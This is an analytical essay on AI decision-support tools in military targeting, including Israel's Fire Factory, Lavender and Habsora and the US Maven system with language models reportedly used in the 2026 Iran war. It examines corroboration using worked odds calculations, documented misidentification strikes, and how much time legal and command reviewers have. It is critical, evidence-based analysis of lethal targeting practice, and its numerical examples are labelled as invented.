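Of the known Israeli tools, Fire Factory is the least consistent with the claim that such tools are used at an early stage. According to Mimran, Dahan and their co-authors, it calculates ammunition, proposes times, and ranks and allocates targets. Its inputs include data on targets that commanders have already authorised, so part of its work comes after an approval. The IDF's account of Habsora and Lavender does not mention Fire Factory.

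Even if Fire Factory only does calculations on targets that people have chosen, the order and timing of strikes can determine who dies. For example, if a schedule moves an attack on a warehouse from midnight to noon, workers may be inside.

Maven goes further into the later stages. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, once a person approves a strike, Maven sends the target information and the order to fire to artillery units through a direct link to their command software. This was part of the purpose from early on. The American general John Cogbill said in 2024 that Scarlet Dragon had begun as an exercise in using AI to find potential targets and then "digitally pass those targets to a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence similarly presents AI, in *What is the kill chain*, as a way to shorten every stage, including the choice of the means of attack.

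Language models came into use for this work during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. It reports that Maven identified and prioritised targets, and that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, provided "an additional reasoning layer".

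Stanley wrote in a sworn statement that a different model, a government version of Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, had enabled American forces to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Asia Times reports that the model runs inside Maven, and Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the statement was authentic. However, Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) explains that the government filed the statement to try to get a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies Musk's data centres. The statement also fits poorly with CSIS's account that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language features until then.

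These accounts establish that AI helped to rank targets and speed up attacks in Iran, but not how much of the ranking came from a language model and how much from older algorithms. That matters little for the claim that AI tools stay in the early stages, because ranking targets for attack goes beyond finding them, whichever software does it. In the American cycle, the ranking shapes the list that the commander approves.

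American officers generally do not claim that AI stays at the early stage. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This defence allows AI into every stage, provided that people keep their judgement over the use of force, so it depends entirely on how good that judgement is. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, worries about the pressure on that judgement. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that commanders use such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

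### The Barisha strike

An attack in Syria shows how closely a strike may follow a detection. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving through the village in a van. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters hit the van while it was still moving.

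Two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards the American troops. Barakat told NPR (2023) that the shortest road to his village ran through Barisha, so a van driving home could have looked much the same. According to the military's report, a pilot thought he saw explosions from the van, which might have meant that it carried weapons, and fired a rocket at the men as they ran. The Pentagon could not confirm what caused the explosions, according to the same report, cited in a KWIT radio transcript (2023). In that broadcast Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm, called the case a misidentification. The military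 rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

On this account, Maven only detected the van, and people judged it hostile. Maven's part was intelligence work by any definition based on function. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone obtained independent information about who was in the van before the helicopters fired. Without the detection, the van might have passed unnoticed, or a soldier might have seen it a moment later and drawn the same conclusion, so the software's share in the two deaths is uncertain. There was, however, no substantial later stage in which someone could have corrected the mistake.

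### Whether intelligence and operations staff need a firewall

Elliott and Cox, the former US military lawyer, argued at length about Fire Factory beneath Elliott's article. Elliott saw it as a red flag that the tool merged target development with capabilities analysis. He wants a firewall between intelligence staff, who work out what a target is, and operations staff, who choose how to attack it, so that "the killers are not also deciding who should be killed". He uses "firewall" to mean workplace structures that stop members of a targeting team from acting outside their expertise.

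Cox answered that no such firewall exists or should exist. Intelligence and operations staff work side by side in military fusion cells, and he said separating them would make targeting less effective and increase the risk to civilians. For Cox, the separation that matters is between those who analyse or advise and those who approve or carry out an attack. He agreed that it would be a problem if the same staff developed the intelligence, approved the target and launched the strike.

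Elliott's best evidence comes from an official inquiry into Australian special forces in Afghanistan. A witness told it that operations staff had become so involved in the analysis that intelligence staff did little more than collate sources, and the inquiry called this a "circumvention of targeting restraints". Cox relied on his own experience and gave no comparable case, but closer contact between the two staffs could protect civilians. Planners learn from intelligence staff which part of a building fighters use and, as Schmitt points out, this knowledge lets them choose tactics and weapons that spare the rest.

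Elliott and Cox disagree less than their tone suggests. Elliott accepts that the staffs sit together, and Cox accepts that analysts should not approve attacks. They still disagree about whether operations staff may influence the assessment of what a target is. Cox is persuasive about information that passes from analysts to planners, but Elliott's worry applies to influence in the other direction. For example, if a squadron has spare bombs for the evening, a doubtful building could start to seem a more certain target. Software that covers both jobs can carry information both ways, and it is unclear from the public descriptions of Fire Factory whether the forces available can affect a target's ranking.

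Neither position gives much support to the claim that AI tools stay in the early stages. If Cox is right, a well-run targeting staff does not separate intelligence from operations, and the only firm boundary is the approval. If Elliott is right, there should be a line between intelligence and operations, and Fire Factory crosses it.

### When a tool is confined to the early stage

Much of the confusion comes from using the same phrase for single tools and whole systems. A tool performs a function and passes on its output, while a system links several tools with the people who use them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, introducing its *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes the systems now in use as different algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and feeding into others. If four tools in a row were each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody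 corrected, the chain would be right about 81 per cent of the time. Each developer could still truthfully call their own tool 95 per cent accurate and purely advisory.

A tool is confined to the early stage when its output goes only to people who are still establishing the facts, and when someone seeks further evidence before anybody acts on it. Lavender meets both conditions if it is the database the IDF describes and analysts follow the rules, but not if officers adopted its recommendations as the press reported. Habsora meets the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on what the analyst does next. The same object detector can meet both in a month-long search for rocket stores and fail to meet them in a raid that evening. Wood and colleagues argue that acceptability should always be judged for a particular use of AI, never for AI as such. The claim that a tool stays in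 the early stage should also be judged use by use.

A whole system stays within intelligence gathering only if every tool in the chain does. Maven is designed to go further, since it ranks the forces that could attack and transmits the order to fire. Israel's tools, taken as a group, also go further because of Fire Factory.

In an attack like the one at Barisha, the claim that AI stays in intelligence gathering is of no use for assessing either the tool or the system. The detector formally belonged to that stage, but the time between the detection and the attack was too short for corroboration and approval to serve their purpose.

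## What makes corroboration count as evidence

Even when there is time for later checks, they count as corroboration only if they compare the nomination with evidence that could show it to be wrong. Suppose a tool suggests that a man is a fighter because his phone is often near a known weapons store. An analyst then watches drone video of the street. This tests the suggestion because the video could show him carrying crates into the store or opening the bakery next door every morning.

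### Activities that resemble corroboration

Repetition is easy to mistake for corroboration. If one unit quotes another's report of an intercepted call, and a third unit cites the quotation, the file contains three reports that agree only because they all come from one call. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

An officer can also check that a file contains a photograph, coordinates, a description and the right signatures. A complete file shows that people followed the procedure, but it can still describe the wrong house.

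Testing a tool on a sample of known cases is more informative, but it measures the tool's average performance, not whether the tool is right about the man with the phone. Small samples also support only weak conclusions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that even if a tool makes no mistakes in a test, testers need 29 cases to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is no higher than 10 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is no higher than 0.1 per cent. Twenty-nine cases are enough for the weaker claim because a tool that errs a tenth of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through them without a mistake. *R-BED* also limits any such conclusion to the population, software version, period and conditions of the test, so a good result from peacetime data would not settle how the tool performs in a war.

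### The sources an analyst can compare

The IDF says it may identify a target based on satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted communications, human sources, airborne and ground sensors, captured documents and public information. Each type of source has its own typical weaknesses.

| Source | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Still imagery | What an object looked like and where it was | It records one moment and cannot show the inside of a building |
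| Video of behaviour | Routines, visitors, what people carry | The camera covers a small area, and viewers have to guess at motives |
| Intercepts and phone data | What people told each other, and where a phone was | Speakers may be wrong or lying, and phones change hands |
| Human sources | Relationships, intentions, what is inside a house | An informant may be mistaken, paid or settling a score |
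| Captured documents | Membership, rank, payments | They may be incomplete or forged, and people share names |
| Public information | A person's job, travels and public life | Rumours spread, and an enemy can plant false stories |

A second source of a different type is usually stronger evidence than a second source of the same type, because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first. RUSI's analysis recommends checking a machine's identification against other types of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the machine is almost 100 per cent certain, "and hopefully even then".

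### The odds rule

A simple rule from probability theory shows how much a source should change an analyst's mind. It works with odds. If one adult in 20 is a fighter, the odds that an adult chosen at random is a fighter are 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that evidence about a fighter divided by the probability of getting it about a civilian. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, since it turns up equally often for both. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, call this ratio the best measure of the value of evidence in court cases. The rule is:

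posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of source 1 × likelihood ratio of source 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst looks at any source, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Multiplying the ratios in this way is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent, which means that one source's result does not help to predict another's among fighters, or among civilians. Two good sources will often agree about fighters simply because the people are fighters, and this is consistent with conditional independence. The rule fails when the sources tend to be wrong about the same civilians.

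In an invented example, an area has 500,000 adults, of whom 25,000 are fighters. A tool that works from phone data correctly classifies 90 per cent of the fighters and 90 per cent of the civilians. It flags 22,500 fighters but also 47,500 civilians, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Analysts then check everyone flagged. If they use sources unrelated to the phone data, they confirm 80 per cent of the flagged fighters and 10 per cent of the flagged civilians. If they go through the same phone data again, they confirm 95 per cent of the flagged fighters and 90 per cent of the flagged civilians.

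| | Fighters | Civilians | Fighters as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 25,000 | 475,000 | 5% |
| Flagged by the tool | 22,500 | 47,500 | 32% |
| Flagged, then confirmed by the independent check | 18,000 | 4,750 | 79% |
| Flagged, then confirmed from the same phone data | 21,375 | 42,750 | 33% |

The odds start at 1 to 19. The tool's likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9, which raises the odds to 9 to 19. The independent check has a ratio of 80 divided by 10, or 8, which raises them to 72 to 19, a probability of 79 per cent. The check on the same phone data has a ratio of 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so it hardly changes the odds.

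The second check looks more reassuring because it confirms over 90 per cent of the list, while the first, independent check confirms less than a third. An analyst who mistook the phone data for an independent source as strong as the tool would multiply the odds by 9 again and conclude that a confirmed person was 81 per cent likely to be a fighter, when the true figure would be 33 per cent.

This independent check removes 4,500 fighters whom the tool had correctly flagged, and it still leaves 4,750 civilians on the list. A further independent check of the same strength would cut the civilians to 475 and raise the fighters' share of the list to 97 per cent, but it would remove another 3,600 fighters and take more staff and time. A force that wants a long list quickly therefore has a reason to prefer the weaker check.

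### What "90 per cent accurate" means

The tool in the example is right about 90 per cent of people, yet 68 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. For 90 per cent of the people it flags to be fighters, it would have to be much more accurate. A list with 22,500 fighters could then include only 2,500 civilians, which means the tool would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the area's civilians. Overall accuracy can be even less informative, since a program that labelled every adult a civilian would be right 95 per cent of the time without identifying any fighters.

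The confusion also occurs in careful work. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) first defines the false-positive rate as the share of non-targets that a method wrongly classifies. A later example starts from a 99 per cent probability that a flagged person is a target and derives a false-positive rate of 1 in 100. But that figure is the share of flagged people who are not targets, which depends on how many civilians were screened. The 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender could be a share of the people it flagged or of all the people it scored.

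It may also be hard to measure how many civilians such a tool flags. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch, in a question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools, identifies it as either Lavender or a system that uses the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which software uses data on people already labelled as members of armed groups to look for similar people in a large unlabelled population. Human Rights Watch thinks the process relies heavily on guesswork. That is harsh on a recognised technique, but nobody can count the civilians the tool has wrongly flagged unless somebody separately establishes which of the unlabelled people are civilians.

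### How separate checks can share a mistake

American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. Intelligence officers had its street address but used a flawed method to locate it on a map. The CIA director's testimony, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, acknowledged that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location, and that the review process did not catch either mistake.

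Officers who looked in several databases and found no embassy at that position could easily have believed they had checked several times. But none of the databases showed that the embassy was there, so looking in another one added no evidence. Someone who knew the street could have corrected them at once. The *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* noted that nobody who might have known the building's real identity was consulted.

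An American air strike in the Afghan province of Takhar on 2 September 2010 shows the same problem with phone data. The target was Muhammad Amin, whom the military described as the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, special forces believed Amin now carried a phone he had once called and was using the alias Zabet Amanullah. Zabet Amanullah was a real person who worked for a parliamentary candidate. Villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believe the strike killed him and nine other civilians.

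Clark's investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, *The Takhar attack* (2011), found that the unit had acted on phone monitoring with almost no human intelligence. Other evidence was available. Amanullah had been living openly in Kabul, and election coverage on national television could have alerted the unit to its mistake. His passport stamps showed he was in India for medical treatment when analysts thought their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan.

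The military did not accept this account. Ten days after the strike, a team from NATO's command and two Afghan ministries reported that it was "very confident" the intended man had been in the vehicle and had died, although it could not rule out civilian casualties (ISAF Joint Command, *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete*, 2010). When Clark pressed the special forces unit, its officers said that the technical evidence was irrefutable and that they had been targeting telephones, not a name, according to passages quoted in emptywheel's *killing democracy with bad intelligence* (2011). Clark's case is much stronger, because the real Muhammad Amin was alive and gave an interview in Pakistan. The officers' answer also fails to address the question of identity, because more monitoring of the phone would have produced more evidence about whoever was carrying it without showing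 whether that person was Amin.

Philosophers of science have debated how far varied evidence is better in general, and a mathematical model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann casts doubt on the idea. Claveau objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that their model treats an unreliable source as one that gives random answers, and compares only fully independent sources with fully dependent ones. Both objections apply to targeting. A phone linked to the wrong man points to that same man every time, rather than giving random answers. Most pairs of intelligence sources are also partly independent. For example, a drone operator may be watching a house only because of an intercept, and may interpret what happens there in light of it.

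### Whether the Israeli checks add independent evidence

The early-stage claim also depends on later stages testing the tools' output independently. The tools work from intelligence the IDF already holds. An analyst must examine the sources behind each Habsora suggestion but needs to consult other sources only where they are relevant.

Suppose Habsora suggests a house because two militants' phones have often been there and an informant has called it a meeting place. By rereading the informant's report and the phone records, or asking a colleague to, the analyst can check whether the software interpreted them correctly. But this won't reveal that the informant lied or that the phones now belong to the militants' cousins. To find that out, she needs new evidence, such as video of the house that the software never processed or a second informant who has no contact with the first.

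The required approval by a second intelligence officer adds an independent reviewer, but not necessarily independent evidence. *R-BED* grades evaluations by how far the people who produce the evidence are separated from those who build or operate a system, and warns that this separation "does not make it correct". A second officer may notice what a tired analyst missed, but if both rely on the same informant, both can be wrong in the same way.

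Better fusion makes this problem worse, because a tool that combines every available source leaves the analyst no unused source to check it against. Real corroboration would then require collecting new information after the nomination, such as by flying a drone again or asking someone who knows the street. The IDF's public account describes no such requirement, although its unpublished procedures may include one. An analyst who already finds a suggestion convincing is likely to see less need for further sources.

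Wolf similarly distinguishes two ways a person can catch a tool's mistakes. One is a "human plausibility test", in which the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the data behind it and judges whether it looks right. The other is to check a feature that the tool has not used. Wolf's example is the reported check that a person flagged by Lavender was male.

Even a new feature may add little, because a check is useful only if it separates the fighters from the civilians who are still on the list. If all the fighters in the invented area were men and half the flagged civilians were women, removing the women would raise the fighters' share of the list from 32 to 49 per cent. But a tool that had learned from known fighters would probably flag few women, and in Wolf's illustration of how such tools work, being female sharply lowers a person's score. If only 5 per cent of the flagged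 civilians were women, removing them would raise the fighters' share to just 33 per cent.

### What a second look at the same sources can catch

Defenders of the procedure can reply that rereading the same sources is still useful. A careful reader can find where a translator missed a joke, an analyst misread a date, or software merged two men with the same name. Even the weak check in the example removes 4,750 civilians from the list. The example assumes that most of the tool's mistakes come from the phone data. If more of them came from the way the software processed the data, rereading would catch more. A check that confirmed 95 per cent of the fighters but only 40 per cent of the civilians would raise the fighters' share of the list to 53 per cent.

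One documented case of such a catch dates from 21 February 2010, when an American drone crew was following a group of vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Screeners, who analysed the video for the crew, were watching the same pictures. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the messages between them. The screeners reported two children beside one of the vehicles. The pilot, annoyed that they were quicker to call out children than rifles, told the controller on the ground that there were "two possible children". He later explained that the crew added "possible" when it wasn't sure of the screeners' report.

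The attack went ahead and killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), which cites shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making. People with the same video had seen something that the crew missed, but their warning had become weaker by the time it reached the controller. The reply is therefore right about errors of reading, translation and identity, provided that whoever finds the error can get others to act on it, but rereading does not help when the original source is wrong.

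### Whether the reviewer can see why the tool flagged someone

A reviewer can properly check a tool's suggestion only if the tool shows what the suggestion is based on, which is usually called explainability. Human Rights Watch argues that users must be able to see how a tool produced its output and which data it used, and warns that machine-learning systems often do not allow this. RUSI's analysis adds that both the analyst and the commander need to understand why a model suggested a target and how it arrived at its level of certainty.

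A list of reasons is more useful to a reviewer than a bare score of 87, which gives them nothing to investigate. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, described possible signs of membership in an armed group, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Lawyers call features like these proxies. They do not make anyone a lawful target, but they may be more common among lawful targets.

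A reviewer who sees the reasons behind a score can look for innocent explanations. For example, after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023, a change of address would have been a poor way to tell a fighter from a civilian, because so many civilians had moved too. Its likelihood ratio in the odds rule would have fallen towards 1. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from a change of address.

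An explanation of the tool's output also shows the analyst which sources the tool has not used. If she does not know whether the tool has already used an informant's report, she cannot tell whether that report corroborates the output or just repeats evidence the output was based on.

Wolf thinks it unlikely that a person could recreate the whole process behind a classification, because it involves so many features and military operations leave little time. Michael Schmitt believes that Israeli analysts can see the raw intelligence behind Habsora's suggestions. This is encouraging, but analysts could see the records without knowing how much weight the software gave each one.

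Research on other decision-support tools suggests ways to present the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. It also describes a design called Evaluative AI, which shows the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. In targeting, such a screen would show the evidence that the man is a fighter beside the evidence that he is a baker. Fact-checkers usually have more time and face less danger than targeting staff, so the benefits may not fully carry over.

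### Looking for evidence against the nomination

Analysts who expect to find a fighter tend to notice what fits and overlook what doesn't, which is called confirmation bias. They can counter this by asking what else could explain the same facts, then looking for evidence that would favor one explanation over the others. American intelligence standards require analysts to consider alternatives and to distinguish their assumptions from the underlying information.

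One strong piece of contrary evidence can outweigh a lot of supporting evidence. After the independent check in the invented example, a flagged man has a 79 per cent chance of being a fighter. Suppose the analyst then finds hospital records showing that he was having an operation on the day he allegedly led an attack. If such a record is 20 times more likely for a civilian than for a fighter, the odds that he is a fighter fall from 72:19 to 3.6:19, or a 16 per cent chance. Amanullah's passport stamps would have been evidence of this kind.

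Someone usually has to look for evidence of civilian use. A force uses its drones and analysts mainly to learn about the enemy, so it may know a lot about a militant's contacts and little about the families on his street. If a file contains no sign of civilian use, that may be because nobody looked for it.

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had mistaken him for an Islamic State attacker. A later review by the US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found physical evidence of a child on the video feed two minutes before the launch. He stressed that it was far from obvious: "You have to be looking for it", according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The reviewers knew that children had died, which made the evidence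 easier to find. Even so, a team member assigned only to look for civilians might have been more likely to see it than colleagues watching for a bomber.

### How certain an attacker must be

Published standards use several phrases for the certainty an attacker needs. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), also by Schmitt, collects the main ones. American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" about the target, and American policy for counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty". The British manual uses "substantial doubt" as its test for holding back. In the Galić case, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless the available information makes it reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. Since 2023 the US Department of Defense has told commanders, in its Law of War Manual,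 to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

None of these phrases comes with a percentage. American intelligence analysts, by contrast, define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so the 79 per cent in the invented example would count as "likely". A commander who hears that a man is likely to be a fighter may not realise that, among a hundred such men, between 20 and 45 could be civilians.

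Schmitt opposes a single threshold. In his view, an attacker may accept more doubt when the target would be very valuable, but must accept less when a mistake would cause more harm. The same 79 per cent might then justify an attack on the commander of a rocket unit but not on one of its drivers. A flexible standard reflects how soldiers make decisions, and a fixed figure would suggest a precision that the evidence rarely has. But it is harder for a reviewer or court to show that an attacker was not certain enough under a flexible standard.

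American policy sometimes treats certainty about the target and certainty about bystanders as separate conditions. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* points out that they may be hard to separate. On one reading, a commander cannot be nearly certain that no non-combatant will die without being nearly certain that the target is a combatant. If a man has a 21 per cent chance of being a civilian, an attack on him has at least that chance of targeting a civilian, even if he is alone.

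A flexible standard carries a further risk when the doubt is about who someone is. The special forces in Takhar thought they were following a senior Taliban official, and under Schmitt's approach a man of that rank would justify accepting more doubt. But the rank belonged to Muhammad Amin, and the man in the car held it only if the phone analysis had identified him correctly. Schmitt responds that attackers should discount a target's value by their uncertainty about the identification. The officers in Takhar considered their technical evidence irrefutable, so they would have seen no reason to discount the target's value.

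## Who reviews and approves a target, and how much time they have

Several people decide, one after another, whether the evidence about a target is good enough and whether to attack it. The most detailed outside account of this process in Israel is *The Tyranny of Context* (2015), by Michael Schmitt and John Merriam, a US Army lawyer. They visited Israeli headquarters and interviewed commanders and military lawyers at the IDF's invitation. Their visit was years before the IDF first used Habsora in operations, and the IDF withheld some details of how it approves air strikes. But the paper describes what each reviewer can refuse, which the IDF's public account mostly leaves out.

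### The authorised intelligence officer

The first reviewer checks an analyst's conclusion that a building or person meets the legal definition of a target. This officer can reject the nomination but cannot order an attack. The IDF says the intelligence officers who identify targets are never the ones who decide to strike them.

The IDF has not published what the officer must read before approving a target. Schmitt, writing for the Lieber Institute in 2024, thought the IDF's procedure probably prescribed specific kinds of verification for some targets, especially sensitive ones, and added that American practice sometimes requires several independent sources. An officer can enforce a rule like that by reading the underlying reports, but the analyst's summary alone lets the officer check little more than whether the conclusion follows from it.

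### The target room

If the officer approves, the file goes to what Mimran and Dahan call the target room. Schmitt calls the equivalent body a mission planning cell, whose members work out whether and how to attack.

Legal advisers ask whether the target is a military objective and whether an attack on it could be proportionate. For planned air strikes, Schmitt and Merriam found that the lawyers worked through a detailed checklist and gave each target one of three marks:

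- Approved: the target is a military objective, and the force may attack it if the strike is proportionate and the attackers take precautions.
- Conditional: the force may attack only if it meets a condition, such as striking a bridge at night, when no civilians are crossing.
- Not approved: the evidence does not show a military objective, or any attack would certainly cause excessive civilian harm.

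In an earlier Gaza conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorneys at War*, lawyers recorded their agreement to a target by ticking a "target card" containing information from intelligence and operations units. Commanders could not overrule the lawyers and attack a "not approved" target, but the lawyers relied on other people for most of the facts.

Engineers, pilots and munitions experts work out what a weapon would do to a particular structure. They can propose a smaller warhead, or an angle of attack that directs the blast away from the house next door. Planners also mark empty ground nearby where the crew can steer a missile if civilians appear. This work can save the neighbours' lives, but the people doing it assume that somebody has identified the right building.

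### The collateral damage estimate

Another planner forecasts the harm to civilians and their property. In American practice, trained and certified staff make an estimate for each weapon under consideration, and the commander sees it alongside the weapon's expected effect on the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) state that the decision to strike must not be based on casualty figures alone.

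The planner cannot refuse a target, but a high estimate can mean that someone more senior has to decide. Cox, the former US military lawyer, described this as the core of the method in his comments beneath Elliott's article. He called the method a standard way of determining which commander can approve an attack, and said that it does not replace the separate judgement about how much civilian harm to expect.

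The estimate required depends on the kind of attack. Planned targets need a formal estimate, usually from analysts in an operations centre. For a fleeting target, an air controller, forward observer or aircrew makes a "field" estimate, typically by voice. An older American instruction that Cox quoted describes this as a "degraded mode" that can increase risk, and requires a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. Attacks in defence of troops need no estimate under this method, although the rule of proportionality still applies.

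Even a careful estimate of civilian deaths cannot correct a mistaken identity. Suppose an analyst has wrongly listed a baker as a fighter, and the baker is at home with his wife and three children. The planner will forecast up to four civilian deaths, leaving out the baker because the file lists him as the target.

### The commander

The commander decides whether the expected military gain justifies the expected civilian harm, and whether to attack. As The Cipher Brief explains, the legal test is whether this judgement was reasonable in the circumstances, and no manual sets how much risk to civilians is acceptable for each type of target.

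Commanders usually see summaries written by other people, but they have the widest power to refuse a strike. Senior Israeli officers told Schmitt and Merriam that they often turned down lawful strikes because of the likely publicity or for wider policy reasons. Political leaders may also help decide on especially sensitive strikes.

An approved strike can still be stopped. Before a planned air strike, Israeli staff are supposed to confirm the target's location and check that it is still a lawful target. If significant new intelligence arrives, everyone involved, including the legal adviser, has to reassess the strike. A pilot who sees unexpected civilians can abort. However, the operations centre often has a better view, and the pilot may rely on its judgement unless he sees something that raises a doubt.

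Sending a decision to a more senior officer helps only if that officer is willing to refuse. Common Dreams, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that mid-level Israeli officers needed senior approval for targets near sites such as schools and health facilities, and that senior commanders "regularly approved" them. The *Times* drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The word "regularly" does not show how many requests the commanders refused or whether they approved the others carelessly.

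### What legal advisers can do, and which files they see

Commanders decide on targets with advice from lawyers. In the American system, the legal adviser makes a recommendation to the officer who validates targets, and that officer may reject it. The Israeli lawyers had something closer to a veto over planned air targets, but their agreement never obliged a commander to attack.

Israeli lawyers also have some protection from pressure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Israeli Lawyers Vet Bombing Targets* (2025), an account of a briefing by an Israeli military lawyer, reports that these lawyers answer only to other military lawyers. The magazine JUSTICE stressed the same independence when it defended Israel's strikes on Iran.

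The 2025 account adds that lawyers vet every target except when ground troops under direct attack need immediate air support. Schmitt and Merriam had found a much larger gap in legal review. Israeli divisions handled urgent targets through small "attack cells", each under an officer who could order strikes within set rules. Lawyers helped to write the rules and advised the division commander, but the cells themselves had no lawyer. An American targeting cell always had one. Former Israeli military lawyers recalled conflicts in which most planned targets ran out within days and almost all later strikes were on urgent targets.

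The IDF may have changed its practice since 2015, or the later briefing may have covered only air strikes. If attack cells still work the old way, the target room will handle a shrinking share of strikes as a war goes on. According to the 2025 account, a local commander could escape legal review by falsely claiming urgency, and would probably get away with it unless he did so often and flagrantly.

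Cox was less troubled by files that no lawyer sees. He argued that commanders are trained in the law and routinely apply it themselves, and that ideally officers would know when to come to him. But he also recalled several times when his objections had prevented a mistake that would "undoubtedly" have caused civilian casualties. The officers who prepared those files had missed the problem, which is good evidence for showing lawyers more files. Elliott replied by citing Todd Huntley, another military lawyer with targeting experience, who holds that a lawyer who sits in an office waiting for questions has failed.

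### American vetting, validation and approval

The American procedure divides the same work differently.

| | Vetting | Validation | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the intelligence accurate? | Would an attack be lawful and serve the commander's aims? | Should the force attack this target in this period? |
| Who answers | The CIA and three Pentagon intelligence agencies | A general or admiral, after legal advice | The joint force commander or a delegate |
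| Main material | The target folder and the agencies' own intelligence | The folder, the agencies' votes and the lawyer's recommendation | A briefing on the proposed list |
| Effect of a refusal | Warns the commander, who may go ahead | Takes the target off the lists for that plan | Keeps the target out of the approved list |

Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the agencies vote only on whether the target matches the description in its file. They can agree, agree with comments, disagree and give reasons, or abstain because they have no relevant expertise or intelligence. If an agency doesn't reply, the staff must not record an abstention, and they must tell the officer who validates the target that the vote is missing. The decision-maker can therefore tell whether four agencies agreed, or whether only one agreed and the other three lacked the expertise or intelligence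 to judge.

The agencies normally have ten working days to answer a request covering about 20 targets. They have 48 hours if the request is expedited, and the command has to explain why it is urgent. The IDF does not mention a vote by outside agencies in its public account.

### Review, supervision and investigation

People use "oversight" for three different activities. Mimran and Dahan use it for work that includes legal review of a proposed target before a strike, when the review can still prevent it.

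Supervision covers the process as a whole. Israeli lawyers supervise when they help a division commander oversee the attack cells, as do headquarters staff when they notice that one officer has approved every file for a month. Supervisors can correct a bad rule or replace a careless officer, but they may know nothing about a particular target.

The IDF has a fact-finding body that investigates exceptional incidents after they happen. Just Security's *Military Justice in the Israel Defense Forces* reports decisions on five of the body's Gaza cases, which involved casualties among aid workers and Palestinian civilians. Investigators can punish people and recommend changes, but they cannot help the people already harmed.

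It is also hard to tell how many mistakes the investigators find. According to a letter to Israel's chief military lawyer, published by Verfassungsblog (2025), the IDF had released no figures after two years of war on how many complaints it was investigating or what stage the cases had reached. Even a good record of investigations would reveal little about whether the reviewers had enough time before the strikes.

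### How many minutes each target gets

A simple formula gives the average time available:

minutes per target = reviewers × 60 ÷ targets per hour

Israel struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war in October 2023, or 36 an hour, according to figures Elliott collected. Mimran had estimated that Southern Command had at most 50 lawyers working in rotation. Elliott guessed that about ten of them were available for targeting at any one time, after allowing for 12-hour shifts, other duties and lawyers not yet called up. If one lawyer reviewed each target, ten lawyers would have had an average of about 17 minutes per target (600 minutes of lawyers' time an hour ÷ 36 targets).

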